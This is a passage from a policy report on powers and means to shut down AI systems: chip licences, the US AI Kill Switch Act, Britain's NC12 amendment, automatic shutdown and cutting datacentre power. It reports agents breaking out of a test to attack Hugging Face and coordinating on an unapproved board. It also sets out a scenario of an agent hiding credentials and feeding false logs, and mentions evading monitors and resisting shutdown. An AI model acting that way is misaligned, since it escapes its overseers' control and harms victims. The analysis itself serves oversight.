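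NVIDIA had a commercial reason to be so emphatic. Chinese regulators had just summoned its executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip it sold in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. No public evidence has emerged that the H20 had these functions, but the regulators' question was reasonable because American lawmakers were proposing to require location checks at the time. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the chip.

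Buyers in other countries might also turn away from chips that Washington could switch off. China is the obvious alternative supplier, but a government that feared an American off-switch would also have to consider whether Beijing could disable Chinese chips. Some buyers might accept the control to get the best chips, particularly if the United States would otherwise refuse to sell to them. NVIDIA's position has softened. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, relays Bloomberg's view that the November announcement was a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement concerned tracking, however, and NVIDIA has not endorsed remote disablement.

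### The signing key

Critics of these schemes fear that whoever steals the signing key could stop everyone's chips. With stop commands, the thief could do this by signing a command that every chip would accept as genuine. With licences, the thief could instead issue licences for captured chips. To stop other people's chips, an attacker would have to prevent the real authority from signing, for example by destroying its keys or keeping its office offline until the licences ran out. A fire or a software fault could also prevent signing. Spare copies of the key would reduce that risk but give thieves more places to steal it from.

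Petrie suggests that chips could require approval from several independent parties. The benefit depends on how many of them have to agree. The table assumes three parties, each with its own key.

| Signatures a chip requires | Keys a thief needs to run captured chips | Parties an attacker must block to stop all chips |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single authority | 1 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 |
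| All three | 3 | 1 |

Requiring all three keys gives the best protection against a captor but is no better than a single authority against sabotage. Requiring two of the three is a reasonable compromise, and it could also reassure foreign buyers. If the American government, the host government and a neutral body each held a key, neither government could run or stop the chips alone. But the neutral body would decide every dispute between them, and the United States might not trust it to refuse a licence after a seizure.

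### A seized datacentre abroad

Suppose a government takes over a datacentre full of American AI chips on its own territory. A location check would not help, because the chips would still be where they were supposed to be. If the new managers disconnected Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA would notice, but the chips would keep working. American companies could withhold software updates and spare parts, and Washington could ban further sales, but the government that seized the chips might still be able to use them for years.

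Licensed chips would be much better in this case. They would stop without anyone at the site having to act so, unlike at Balikpapan, the plan would not depend on frightened employees. The captor would get at most the work that the current licences still allowed. An invader might not get even that if fighting had damaged the power supply and repairs took longer than the licences lasted. However, the captor could hold the staff hostage and demand a renewal. Stopping the chips would also not protect the model weights.

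An invasion is fairly easy to recognise, but a seizure by the host government can be harder to identify. The government might call it a lawful nationalisation, or appoint a new manager during a tax dispute. American officials would have to decide whether that justified shutting down computers that the host's banks and hospitals relied on, even though the chips might legally belong to a local company. If they made a mistake, the United States would lose the trust of its other customers. The decision would be easier to defend if the sales contract had specified the conditions for a shutdown.

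Such a contract would require the host's knowledge and probably its consent. Aramco had wanted the host's consent for the oil plan, but American officials refused to seek it. Secrecy would be impractical anyway if operators had to renew their chips' licences regularly. Some governments would refuse the terms, and the United States would then have to choose between selling them chips that work without a licence and not selling to them at all.

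None of the chip designs or bills described here amounts to a plan for a seized datacentre. They do not specify who would declare a datacentre seized, how quickly the licences would end, or what would happen to the staff. The United States may have a secret plan, as it did for Saudi oil. Any such plan could not rely on licences to disable the chips now in service, because those chips run without them.

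## Who may order an AI system shut down: British and American proposals and company practice

A developer can switch off its own model, so a government's power to order a shutdown matters when the developer does not think anything is wrong, acts too slowly or does not want to lose the income. In 2026, legislators in Washington and London each proposed giving their government this power.

The American sponsors had in mind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been exchanging messages on an unapproved board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

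The American government had also just acted against another developer, Anthropic, using a law meant for something else. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, says the Commerce Department "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. In a debate on 16 June, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, described the Fable 5 decision more narrowly, as withdrawing foreign nationals' access. On either account, the American government could already cut off British users' access to a model without asking Britain.

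### Which companies the American bill covers

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though they could reintroduce it.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that runs a large AI system, or a product built on one, and offers it to others as an online service. It applies only if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices.

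A cloud provider that sells access to another company's model would probably qualify if it earned enough, but a firm that only runs the data centre probably would not. A company that trained a very powerful model but sold nothing would not qualify either, even though its model could escape just as easily.

The $100 million test depends on the price of chips. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about 104 days. If the price halves, the same training run costs $50 million and the model falls outside the definition, although it is just as capable. The homeland security secretary would have to update both definitions every year and could correct for price changes.

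Each company would need the technical ability to stop the model running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not explain how shutting the system down differs from stopping the model. Presumably a full shutdown also stops the software around the model, such as the programs that carry out an agent's actions.

Lieu's office says the bill also requires the ability to slow a system down, but under the text the secretary must only consider requiring milder measures of this kind. These include slowing a system, switching off one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. A backup would matter a great deal to a hospital that used the model to schedule operations, so that measure would be worth making compulsory.

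None of the four abilities affects copies that someone else is running, so a company that had published its model's weights could stop only its own service.

### When the secretary could give an order

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, meaning one of the following:

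- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting at its own weights without permission.

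A secretary could order a shutdown only after an incident had happened, so good evidence that a model was about to attack the power grid would not be enough on its own. But only one item on the list of qualifying incidents requires harm, and an agent that hid a minor mistake from a monitor might satisfy another. With software this widely used, a secretary who wanted a qualifying incident could probably find one. The main legal limit would then be that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

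The bill does not fit either of that summer's cases very well, although its sponsors present it as an answer to both. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke out. The government could reply that Hugging Face was not part of the test, and the bill's definition of red-teaming supports that reading because it requires a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have an argument too. In the Anthropic case, the government was worried about what the models could do. Hacking ability is not on the bill's list, so the Commerce Department would still have needed its export law.

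Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, says it lets the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only where it describes the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take. The secretary can give orders only under a stricter condition.

The list also leaves out the capture of an AI system. If a gang seized a datacentre or an employee sold the weights, there would be no covered incident unless the AI system itself then misbehaved.

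The government might also hear about an incident too late. A company would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it, which is reasonable for a written account but too slow for a fast-moving emergency. The secretary would have to learn of such an emergency from victims, the news or a company that chose to report early.

### After the order

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and the records of its activity, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance by audit or inspection. Keeping the weights is right for a compromised system, because investigators need the evidence and the company may be able to restart a repaired version. But if attackers captured a datacentre to get the weights, keeping them could let the attackers succeed. A company that also planned to erase its weights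 if it lost a datacentre would have to make sure its staff never confused the two procedures.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling and no expiry date for the order.

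Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the maximum fine, a company that just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its model would take in more than the fine each day, so it might find it cheaper to pay than to obey. The attorney general could also sue, and a company would find it harder to ignore a judge's order.

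### A switch that nobody has to test

The bill does not require drills. Companies would have to maintain the ability to shut a system down, and the secretary would publish voluntary standards for doing so, but the only compulsory check comes after an order. The secretary might be able to add tests by regulation. Without tests, a company could discover during an emergency that its shutdown procedure depended on a server that had since been replaced.

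Another clause makes this worse by excusing a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is sensible for paperwork and small faults, but it could also excuse a switch that failed when the secretary ordered its use, even if the switch, unlike the firing circuits at Remagen and Chonhar, had not passed a recent test.

### The British amendment

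Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed a different approach in the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The amendment had 11 other sponsors, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with an independent. ControlAI, a campaign group that also supports the American bill, worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

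NC12 would have allowed ministers to create "last-resort powers" through later regulations, so passing it would not by itself have created those powers. The table compares NC12 with the American bill.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | A secretary of state, meaning a senior minister |
| Grounds | A listed incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has helped to compromise an important network, with a catastrophic risk |
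| Most drastic order | Shut down the AI system | Shut down the whole datacentre |
| Preparation | Ability to carry out four actions | Installed equipment, a secure channel for the order and regular exercises |
| Before restarting | No conditions | An incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence |
| Report to the legislature | Yes, with no deadline | Within seven days, with efforts to arrange a debate |

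A minister could have acted before any deaths or damage if there was a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious harm to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The power would have applied whether the AI acted by itself or on a hacker's instructions. This is a better trigger for an emergency than the American one because it depends on how bad things are likely to get.

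NC12's preparations are also better. The secure channel would help a datacentre tell a real order from a forgery, a problem the American bill leaves to the companies and officials. The exercises would check that an order could reach the datacentre and that staff could carry it out safely. NC12 would also make it an offence to neglect these preparations, whereas the American bill reserves its larger fine for disobeying a shutdown order.

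The power is much blunter because shutting a datacentre stops every customer's work. NC12 did not require the minister to weigh that disruption or try a smaller measure first. A mistaken shutdown could also last longer than in America, because the datacentre could not reopen until the review was complete. A hospital that kept its records there would have to wait for the report even if it had never used the AI system under review.

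NC12's provision for the High Court applied only when the government used its enforcement powers, for instance by closing the premises or turning off the systems itself because it believed that the operator was breaking the rules or about to. The court could then cancel the measures or order compensation. An operator who obeyed the original order but thought it mistaken could not use this provision, though they could presumably have asked for an ordinary judicial review.

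### From the Commons to the Lords

MPs debated NC12 on 16 June alongside many other amendments. Sobel argued that British datacentres were worth having partly because the government could regulate them, and noted that Greater London was the largest datacentre market in Europe. He had told *The Telegraph* that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. The bill went to the Lords without his clause and had its second reading there on 14 July, according to Westminster Brief.

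Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 21 August. It extended the duties from datacentres to large-scale providers of AI systems, which are more likely to know what a model is doing, and added a prison term of up to two years for non-compliance. The redrafting seems to have introduced a mistake. The clause on written notice and access to the High Court still referred to subsection 6, which now set out the prison terms, while the enforcement powers had moved to subsection 7. Read literally, these safeguards no longer applied to the enforcement powers, though Parliament could easily have fixed this.

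Kidron also proposed that certain AI services should need approval from the government's AI Security Institute before becoming available in Britain. Providers would have to show that their services could not evade human oversight or resist shutdown. This would be very hard to prove, since a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

### Why the government said no

On 11 September, the Cabinet Office rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". It said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reproduces the BBC's account of the reasoning, which was that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that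 a British switch would give little protection and said that superintelligent systems built in the United States would "steamroll" the country anyway.

The objection is strong where the dangerous system runs abroad. If agents in an American datacentre attacked British hospitals, shutting down British datacentres would not stop the attack and might take down the hospitals' own computers. Britain could cut its users off from the model, but the agents would not need British users to continue the attack. The government might also want to keep its own AI systems running to defend against it.

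But the objection does not cover the case NC12 describes best, in which an AI system running in a British datacentre is damaging British networks. A British order could stop that system, or at least the copies in the building. The government could reasonably have argued that the case was too rare to justify the cost and risk of the equipment. In public, it responded about models in general and did not say what a minister should do if an operator in London refused to act.

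Critics also wanted Parliament to deal with Britain's dependence on foreign technology. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the view that British firms need to rely on it less. In the June debate, Onwurah cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market, and raised the Fable 5 decision as a warning. Another committee chair told MPs that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. A British shutdown power would not address switches controlled from the United States or China. The Commons nevertheless voted 255 to 77 against an amendment requiring a strategy on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

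### What the government proposed for itself

Ministers were willing to take other powers over technology. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), from a week before the rejection, contains government amendments that would let a minister order certain organisations to remove, disable or modify a supplier's products if using them could endanger national security. The organisations are mainly those that provide essential services or the goods those services depend on.

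On its face, this could cover an AI service. A minister could tell a water company to stop using a particular model, and might be able to tell a datacentre to disable a particular make of chip. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate, which NC12 did not require. But it would be addressed to the organisation using the product, so the developer could keep serving its other customers. The minister would also have to allow a reasonable time for compliance and, where practicable, consult both the organisation and the supplier first, unless national security ruled that out. The procedure seems better suited to removing a distrusted supplier's equipment over several months than to stopping an attack the same day. The minister could also forbid the recipient to reveal the order's existence, whereas NC12 required a public report within a week.

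On 19 October the government tabled another amendment, this one specifically about AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Regulations and a consultation with industry would settle the details later. A critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), interprets the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. An inspection could show that a company's shutdown procedure did not work, but that finding would not entitle a minister to stop the model.

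The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November. The bill was still going through Parliament, and its wording was not yet final, when Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) appeared four days later.

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, then called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This is consistent with the September decision, since a government that thinks a national switch is useless has good reason to want an international agreement. But each signatory would still need someone with the legal power to order a shutdown on its own territory, and Burnham's government had just rejected a proposal to create that power.

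### OpenAI and automatic shutdown

OpenAI has said that it aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases, which would predelegate the decision to a machine. The emergency firing orders at Remagen also predelegated a decision, but a captain still had to see the tanks and decide that the condition was met.

The argument for an automatic system is speed. Under the American bill, a secretary would need to hear of the incident, consult two other officials, make a formal finding and get an order to the company. That could easily take hours, and hundreds of agents working together could do a great deal in that time. An automatic system would also work at night and regardless of lost revenue.

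False activation is the main difficulty. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent sessions a day and wrongly identifies one in a million as a severe emergency. If each alarm shut down the whole service, the service would go down about once a day. If an equally accurate second monitor had to agree, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, both would be wrong about the same session only once in roughly 2,700 years. But two monitors with similar training would often make the same mistakes, so false shutdowns would be far more frequent than that.

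The company could limit the damage by letting the software stop only the suspicious session, and requiring a person's approval or much stronger evidence for anything larger. This restriction would be a drawback in a case like the July break-in, where agents were cooperating across sessions and stopping one of 700 would have achieved very little.

OpenAI's aim seems to go further than Gruetzemacher's advice, which keeps officials in charge of each step against an AI that is resisting. Automatically shutting down one company's service is easier to justify than automatically cutting power to a region, because the company can restart its model within hours. An AI that understood the monitoring software could avoid triggering it, so a person would still need to be able to use the switch when the software detected nothing wrong.

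Neither legislative proposal requires or forbids an automatic switch, and neither settles who would pay if one were triggered by mistake and stopped a customer's business.

### Preventing abuse

Klaassen and Frazier ask who decides to use a kill switch, what it switches off and when its use is justified. The American bill is clearest about who decides, but much of the risk of abuse lies in giving someone that power. An administration that disliked an AI company could cite a minor act of concealment by the company's model and order a shutdown. The company would go offline at once. Even if it won in court months later, many of its customers would have left, and the bill provides no compensation.

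Secure channels would not help, because the order would be authentic, as Hitler's demolition decree of March 1945 was. The requirements to consult, act proportionately and report to Congress would help somewhat, but the other two officials have no veto, and all three serve the same president.

Supporters have a good answer to part of this criticism, which is that the government was able to act against Anthropic anyway, under an export law with no procedure designed for the purpose. A statute with defined grounds, a written finding and an appeal could restrain officials as well as empower them if it replaced these improvised methods. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave the export law in place, so an administration could use whichever law was more convenient.

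The case for making companies maintain a working switch is stronger than the case for the secretary's power to use it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees the largest developers can shut their systems down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers with reliable controls will be able to sell into riskier markets. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, though voters might divide more sharply over whether a particular administration should control it.

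Congress could make the power to order a shutdown harder to abuse without slowing it down. An order might take effect immediately but expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it. The government would have to produce its evidence while the system was off, and a company that received a mistaken or malicious order would not have to wait for the official who issued it to admit fault. The judge would need technical advice at short notice, and a week might not be enough to understand what a model had done. But renewal would require only enough evidence to justify keeping the system off a little longer, and investigators could still examine the preserved weights and records properly later.

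## Cutting off a datacentre's power and network

Neither H.R. 9917 nor NC12 is law. If a developer could not or would not stop a dangerous model today, an official might consider cutting off electricity to the datacentre running it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concluded that neither the US federal government nor the states could do this both quickly and lawfully.

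The paper covers facilities in the United States that run trained models. Inference needs far less computing power than training, so a model can run in a smaller, less conspicuous building than the one where it was trained, and officials would have many more buildings to search.

### Six steps, from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of escalation. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

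| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the AI | Its developer and the firm using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
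| 4. Shut down the facility | Datacentre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to cut its network links | Internet carriers, exchanges, the building's operator | One missed link is enough to defeat it, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Disconnect it from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI is using computers abroad |

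In tests, AI agents have shown signs of being able to evade monitoring, and they have used accounts their operators did not know about. Some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down.

Officials would turn to the grid only if everything else had failed. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or might have lost control of the model. The AI might have used the developer's own passwords and monitoring against it, or people might argue for too long about whether the situation was serious enough. These failures are not independent, because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, a capable AI could cause all four by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. All four could therefore coincide more often than once in 10,000 cases, which would be the rate if each had an independent one-in-ten chance.

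Disagreement could cause enough delay even without deception. The research organisation RAND ran an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a key need was to establish who was responsible for the attack before shaping an international response.

### An agent on rented machines

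To illustrate the problem, Colgan and colleagues describe a moderately dangerous system in a building that investigators could find. A mid-sized firm licenses a model from its developer and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation datacentre, which houses many companies' computers. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the agent or its machines, so the developer cannot shut the agent down.

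Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more login credentials under the firm's verified billing arrangements, so nobody has a complete list to cancel. It starts taking payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders. Throughout, it feeds the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

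The example is convincing because every company in it could be behaving normally. The victims would probably notice first and complain to the firm, which would check its logs and deny wrongdoing in good faith. The datacentre operator would have to weigh an accusation from strangers against a paying customer's denial, and could be sued for disconnecting the wrong tenant.

The colocation operator's own records might settle whether a tenant's AI agent has been compromised. The building's electricity meters and network equipment do not belong to the tenant, and the agent may not have gained access to them. Their records would not show what the agent was doing, but heavy traffic while the tenant's logs show idle machines would justify a closer look. If convinced, the operator could cut off that tenant and leave the others running.

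Cutting off a datacentre's power and network would stop the agent only if it had no copy elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that unplugging is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which can be sent over a ten-gigabit connection in less than 15 minutes. The copy would still need enough suitable chips to run on. Even if there were no copy, the victims would have to find and close every account the agent had opened in their systems.

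### The missing legal power

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the agent, backup power, and legal and institutional doubts. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the people who wrote American electricity law did not foresee having to disconnect an industrial site urgently because its computers were harming people thousands of miles away.

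The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but Congress wrote them mainly to keep power flowing. The energy secretary can order power plants to run and utilities to make temporary connections when supply is short. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. An administration that reads the law so broadly might also try to use it to disconnect a datacentre. The owner would sue, and the utility might wait for a judge's decision before acting.

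A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to have equipment for cutting off their power when an electricity shortage forces the grid operator to impose blackouts. The equipment would work just as well on a datacentre running a rogue AI, but the law allows its use only in a shortage.

If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. An American judge can issue a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side, and such an order has been used to unplug computers before. In March 2011 Microsoft and federal marshals removed the servers that controlled Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, from hosting companies in seven American cities. The spam largely stopped that day. But Microsoft had filed its case the month before, after a long investigation, and the spammers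 did not know it was coming. A month is far too long when an agent might copy itself at the first sign of trouble.

The gap in the law matters mainly when the danger is serious but disputed and the people who control the machines refuse to stop them. No order is necessary if the operator is willing to act, and in an emergency that threatened civilisation, officials would probably ignore the legal obstacles. Disputed cases are also where a government could most easily misuse a shutdown power, so a new law would need to specify what evidence is enough to use it.

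Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. That criticism is fair for H.R. 9917 but less so for NC12, which requires equipment and drills. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also addressed how to carry out a shutdown. According to Perez, it would have required developers, and in some circumstances the operators of computing clusters, to maintain the ability to shut down.

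### When the grid supply fails

Even if officials got a utility to disconnect a datacentre, the computers inside would most likely keep running. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, explains why in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. An uninterruptible power supply sits between the grid and the computers. It switches to batteries as soon as the voltage drops and runs on them until the generators start. Some sites have units of 2 to 5 megawatts that each supply a large group of machines, while others put a small unit in every rack.

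A third design stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which keeps the power on while a diesel engine starts. A site with batteries usually returns to the grid by itself soon after the voltage recovers, but someone normally has to switch a flywheel system back by hand.

Backup generators can keep a datacentre running for days. In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, and the datacentres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Virginia's environmental agency, cited in Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. Fuel is the main limit. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site would need about 27,000 litres an hour, which is most of a road tanker's load. Officials could wait for the fuel to run out, but an AI agent could do a great deal in that time.

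Some newer AI sites have less backup power. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had left out on-site generators and uninterruptible power supplies for the AI chips at a new datacentre in Atlanta, because it considered the local grid reliable enough. Cutting the grid supply there would stop those chips almost at once. Officials would need to know in advance whether a site's chips have backup power.

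### Three disconnections in Virginia

Northern Virginia has the world's largest collection of datacentres, and many of them have disconnected from the grid at the same time on three occasions since 2024. These disconnections were unintended, but they show what happens to the computers and the grid when many large sites suddenly disconnect.

At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line against lightning failed. Automatic switches kept trying to restore the line, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the protective equipment cleared all six correctly. But many of the datacentres had controls that count disturbances and move the site to backup power after three within a minute. When the third came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid and stayed off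 for hours because staff had to reconnect the sites by hand.

NERC found that the customers' own equipment disconnected all of the roughly 1,500 megawatts lost that evening. An engineer who designs power systems for Amazon's datacentres makes the same point in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. Inside the building, a switch to backup power looks like a success because the facility keeps computing without losing a transaction.

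On 17 February 2025 another high-voltage line malfunctioned. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that roughly 40 datacentres switched to backup power simultaneously. The grid again lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, equal to that of more than a million homes.

The third event was more than twice as large. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure disabled a 230-kilovolt line, and datacentres using 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM, which runs the regional grid, saw total demand fall from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a drop of nearly 4%. The two waves add up to slightly more than the overall drop, perhaps because some sites reconnected in between. McLaughlin reported for Reuters that people could feel the disturbance from Washington to Chicago.

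These events were further from causing a blackout than some reporting suggests. Reuters' *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025) calls the first one a near-miss and describes operators cutting back power plants to avoid cascading outages. According to NERC's review, however, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled in about four minutes, and neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level. In 2026 PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, when its standard allows 30. The trend towards larger datacentres is more worrying than any one of the three events. John Moura of NERC told Reuters that, as datacentres grow, the grid cannot withstand the loss of 1,500-megawatt sites. *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reports NERC's warning of cascading outages if nobody regulates the largest sites.

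A deliberate disconnection could be much safer than these accidents. A single 100-megawatt site would have been a thousandth of PJM's demand that July morning, and losing it would barely affect the grid. Disconnecting a campus of several thousand megawatts is riskier, because the voltage rise might push neighbouring datacentres onto backup power too. With a few minutes' warning, grid operators could reduce generation as demand fell, which they had no chance to do in Virginia. They would also need to control the reconnection, since a large block of demand returning all at once causes the opposite problem. An official who ordered a utility to open the switch immediately, without telling the grid operator, would put the grid at risk while the AI kept running on backup power.

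### Orders to switch to backup power

In 2026 the Energy Department used its emergency powers to move datacentres off the grid. During a severe winter storm in January, it allowed grid operators in several regions, including Texas, to call on backup generators at datacentres and other large sites. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that let an electricity distributor direct "large-load customers" to switch to backup power if necessary.

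These orders free electricity for homes and hospitals. A datacentre that obeys one keeps computing on its own generators, so the orders are no use for stopping an AI. They do show that the federal government can give a grid company authority over a datacentre's supply at short notice. A future shutdown law could use the same mechanism, but it would have to cover the generators as well as the grid connection.

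New reliability rules may help more modestly. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate grid, told NERC to write enforceable standards for datacentres and similar sites by the end of the year. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals in November. The rules are meant to stop datacentres from disconnecting from the grid at every brief dip in voltage, and NERC expects to set the minimum requirements for this in 2027.

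Under its draft criteria, NERC would also register sites with a connected load of at least 20 megawatts, which it does not do at present. The register would at least give officials a list of whom to call, but it would miss the smaller sites where Colgan and colleagues expect some dangerous models to run.

Some planned sites will have no grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered datacentre that Amazon is developing in West Texas, and another 30 miles away, of about 2 gigawatts, that Microsoft is developing with Chevron. Amazon's would use twice as much electricity as all the sites that disconnected in July 2026 combined. An order to stop would have to go to whoever runs the turbines, which could be the same company that was refusing to switch off the AI. But stopping an off-grid site would not disturb the public grid, so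 officials could act without first coordinating with a grid operator.

### The emergency power-off button

Many computer rooms have a button that cuts the power to every machine in the room, including power from the batteries. The American electrical code has long required this kind of control in computer rooms that use its more lenient wiring rules. The control is meant for fires, when it protects firefighters from electric shock and stops the air-conditioning from feeding the flames. The button is usually wired directly to the electrical equipment, so it works even if an intruder or an AI has taken over the software. Perez recommends that the means of stopping an AI agent should work independently of the agent, and a hard-wired button meets that condition.

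The code used to require the controls at the main exit doors, where people escaping a fire could reach them. People could also press them there by accident, and some mistook the button for the one that opens the door. In a survey published in 2013 by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, about half of the datacentre operators who had suffered an outage named accidental use of the button or other human error as a cause. The survey put both in one category, so it doesn't show how many outages the button caused.

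People have also misused it deliberately. In April 2007 a computer contractor at California's grid operator, angry with his employer, broke the glass over an emergency button and shut down part of its datacentre. The grid stayed up, but the operator temporarily lost access to its electricity trading market. A sudden loss of power can also damage equipment or data. British Airways had to cancel hundreds of flights in May 2017 after an engineer disconnected the supply at a datacentre near Heathrow and the power came back in an uncontrolled way. Pressing an emergency button by accident risks the same kind of damage, though no button was involved in that incident.

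Datacentres put covers and alarms on their buttons, and the 2011 edition of the code dropped the requirement to put the controls at the exit doors. It also allowed the most critical computer rooms to omit the controls if the operator met several conditions, including smoke detection, fire suppression, an approved procedure for cutting the power, and qualified staff always available to tell firefighters how to do it. The German high command responded to the accident at Mülheim in a similar way, by taking the charges off the bridges and relying on people to put them back in time.

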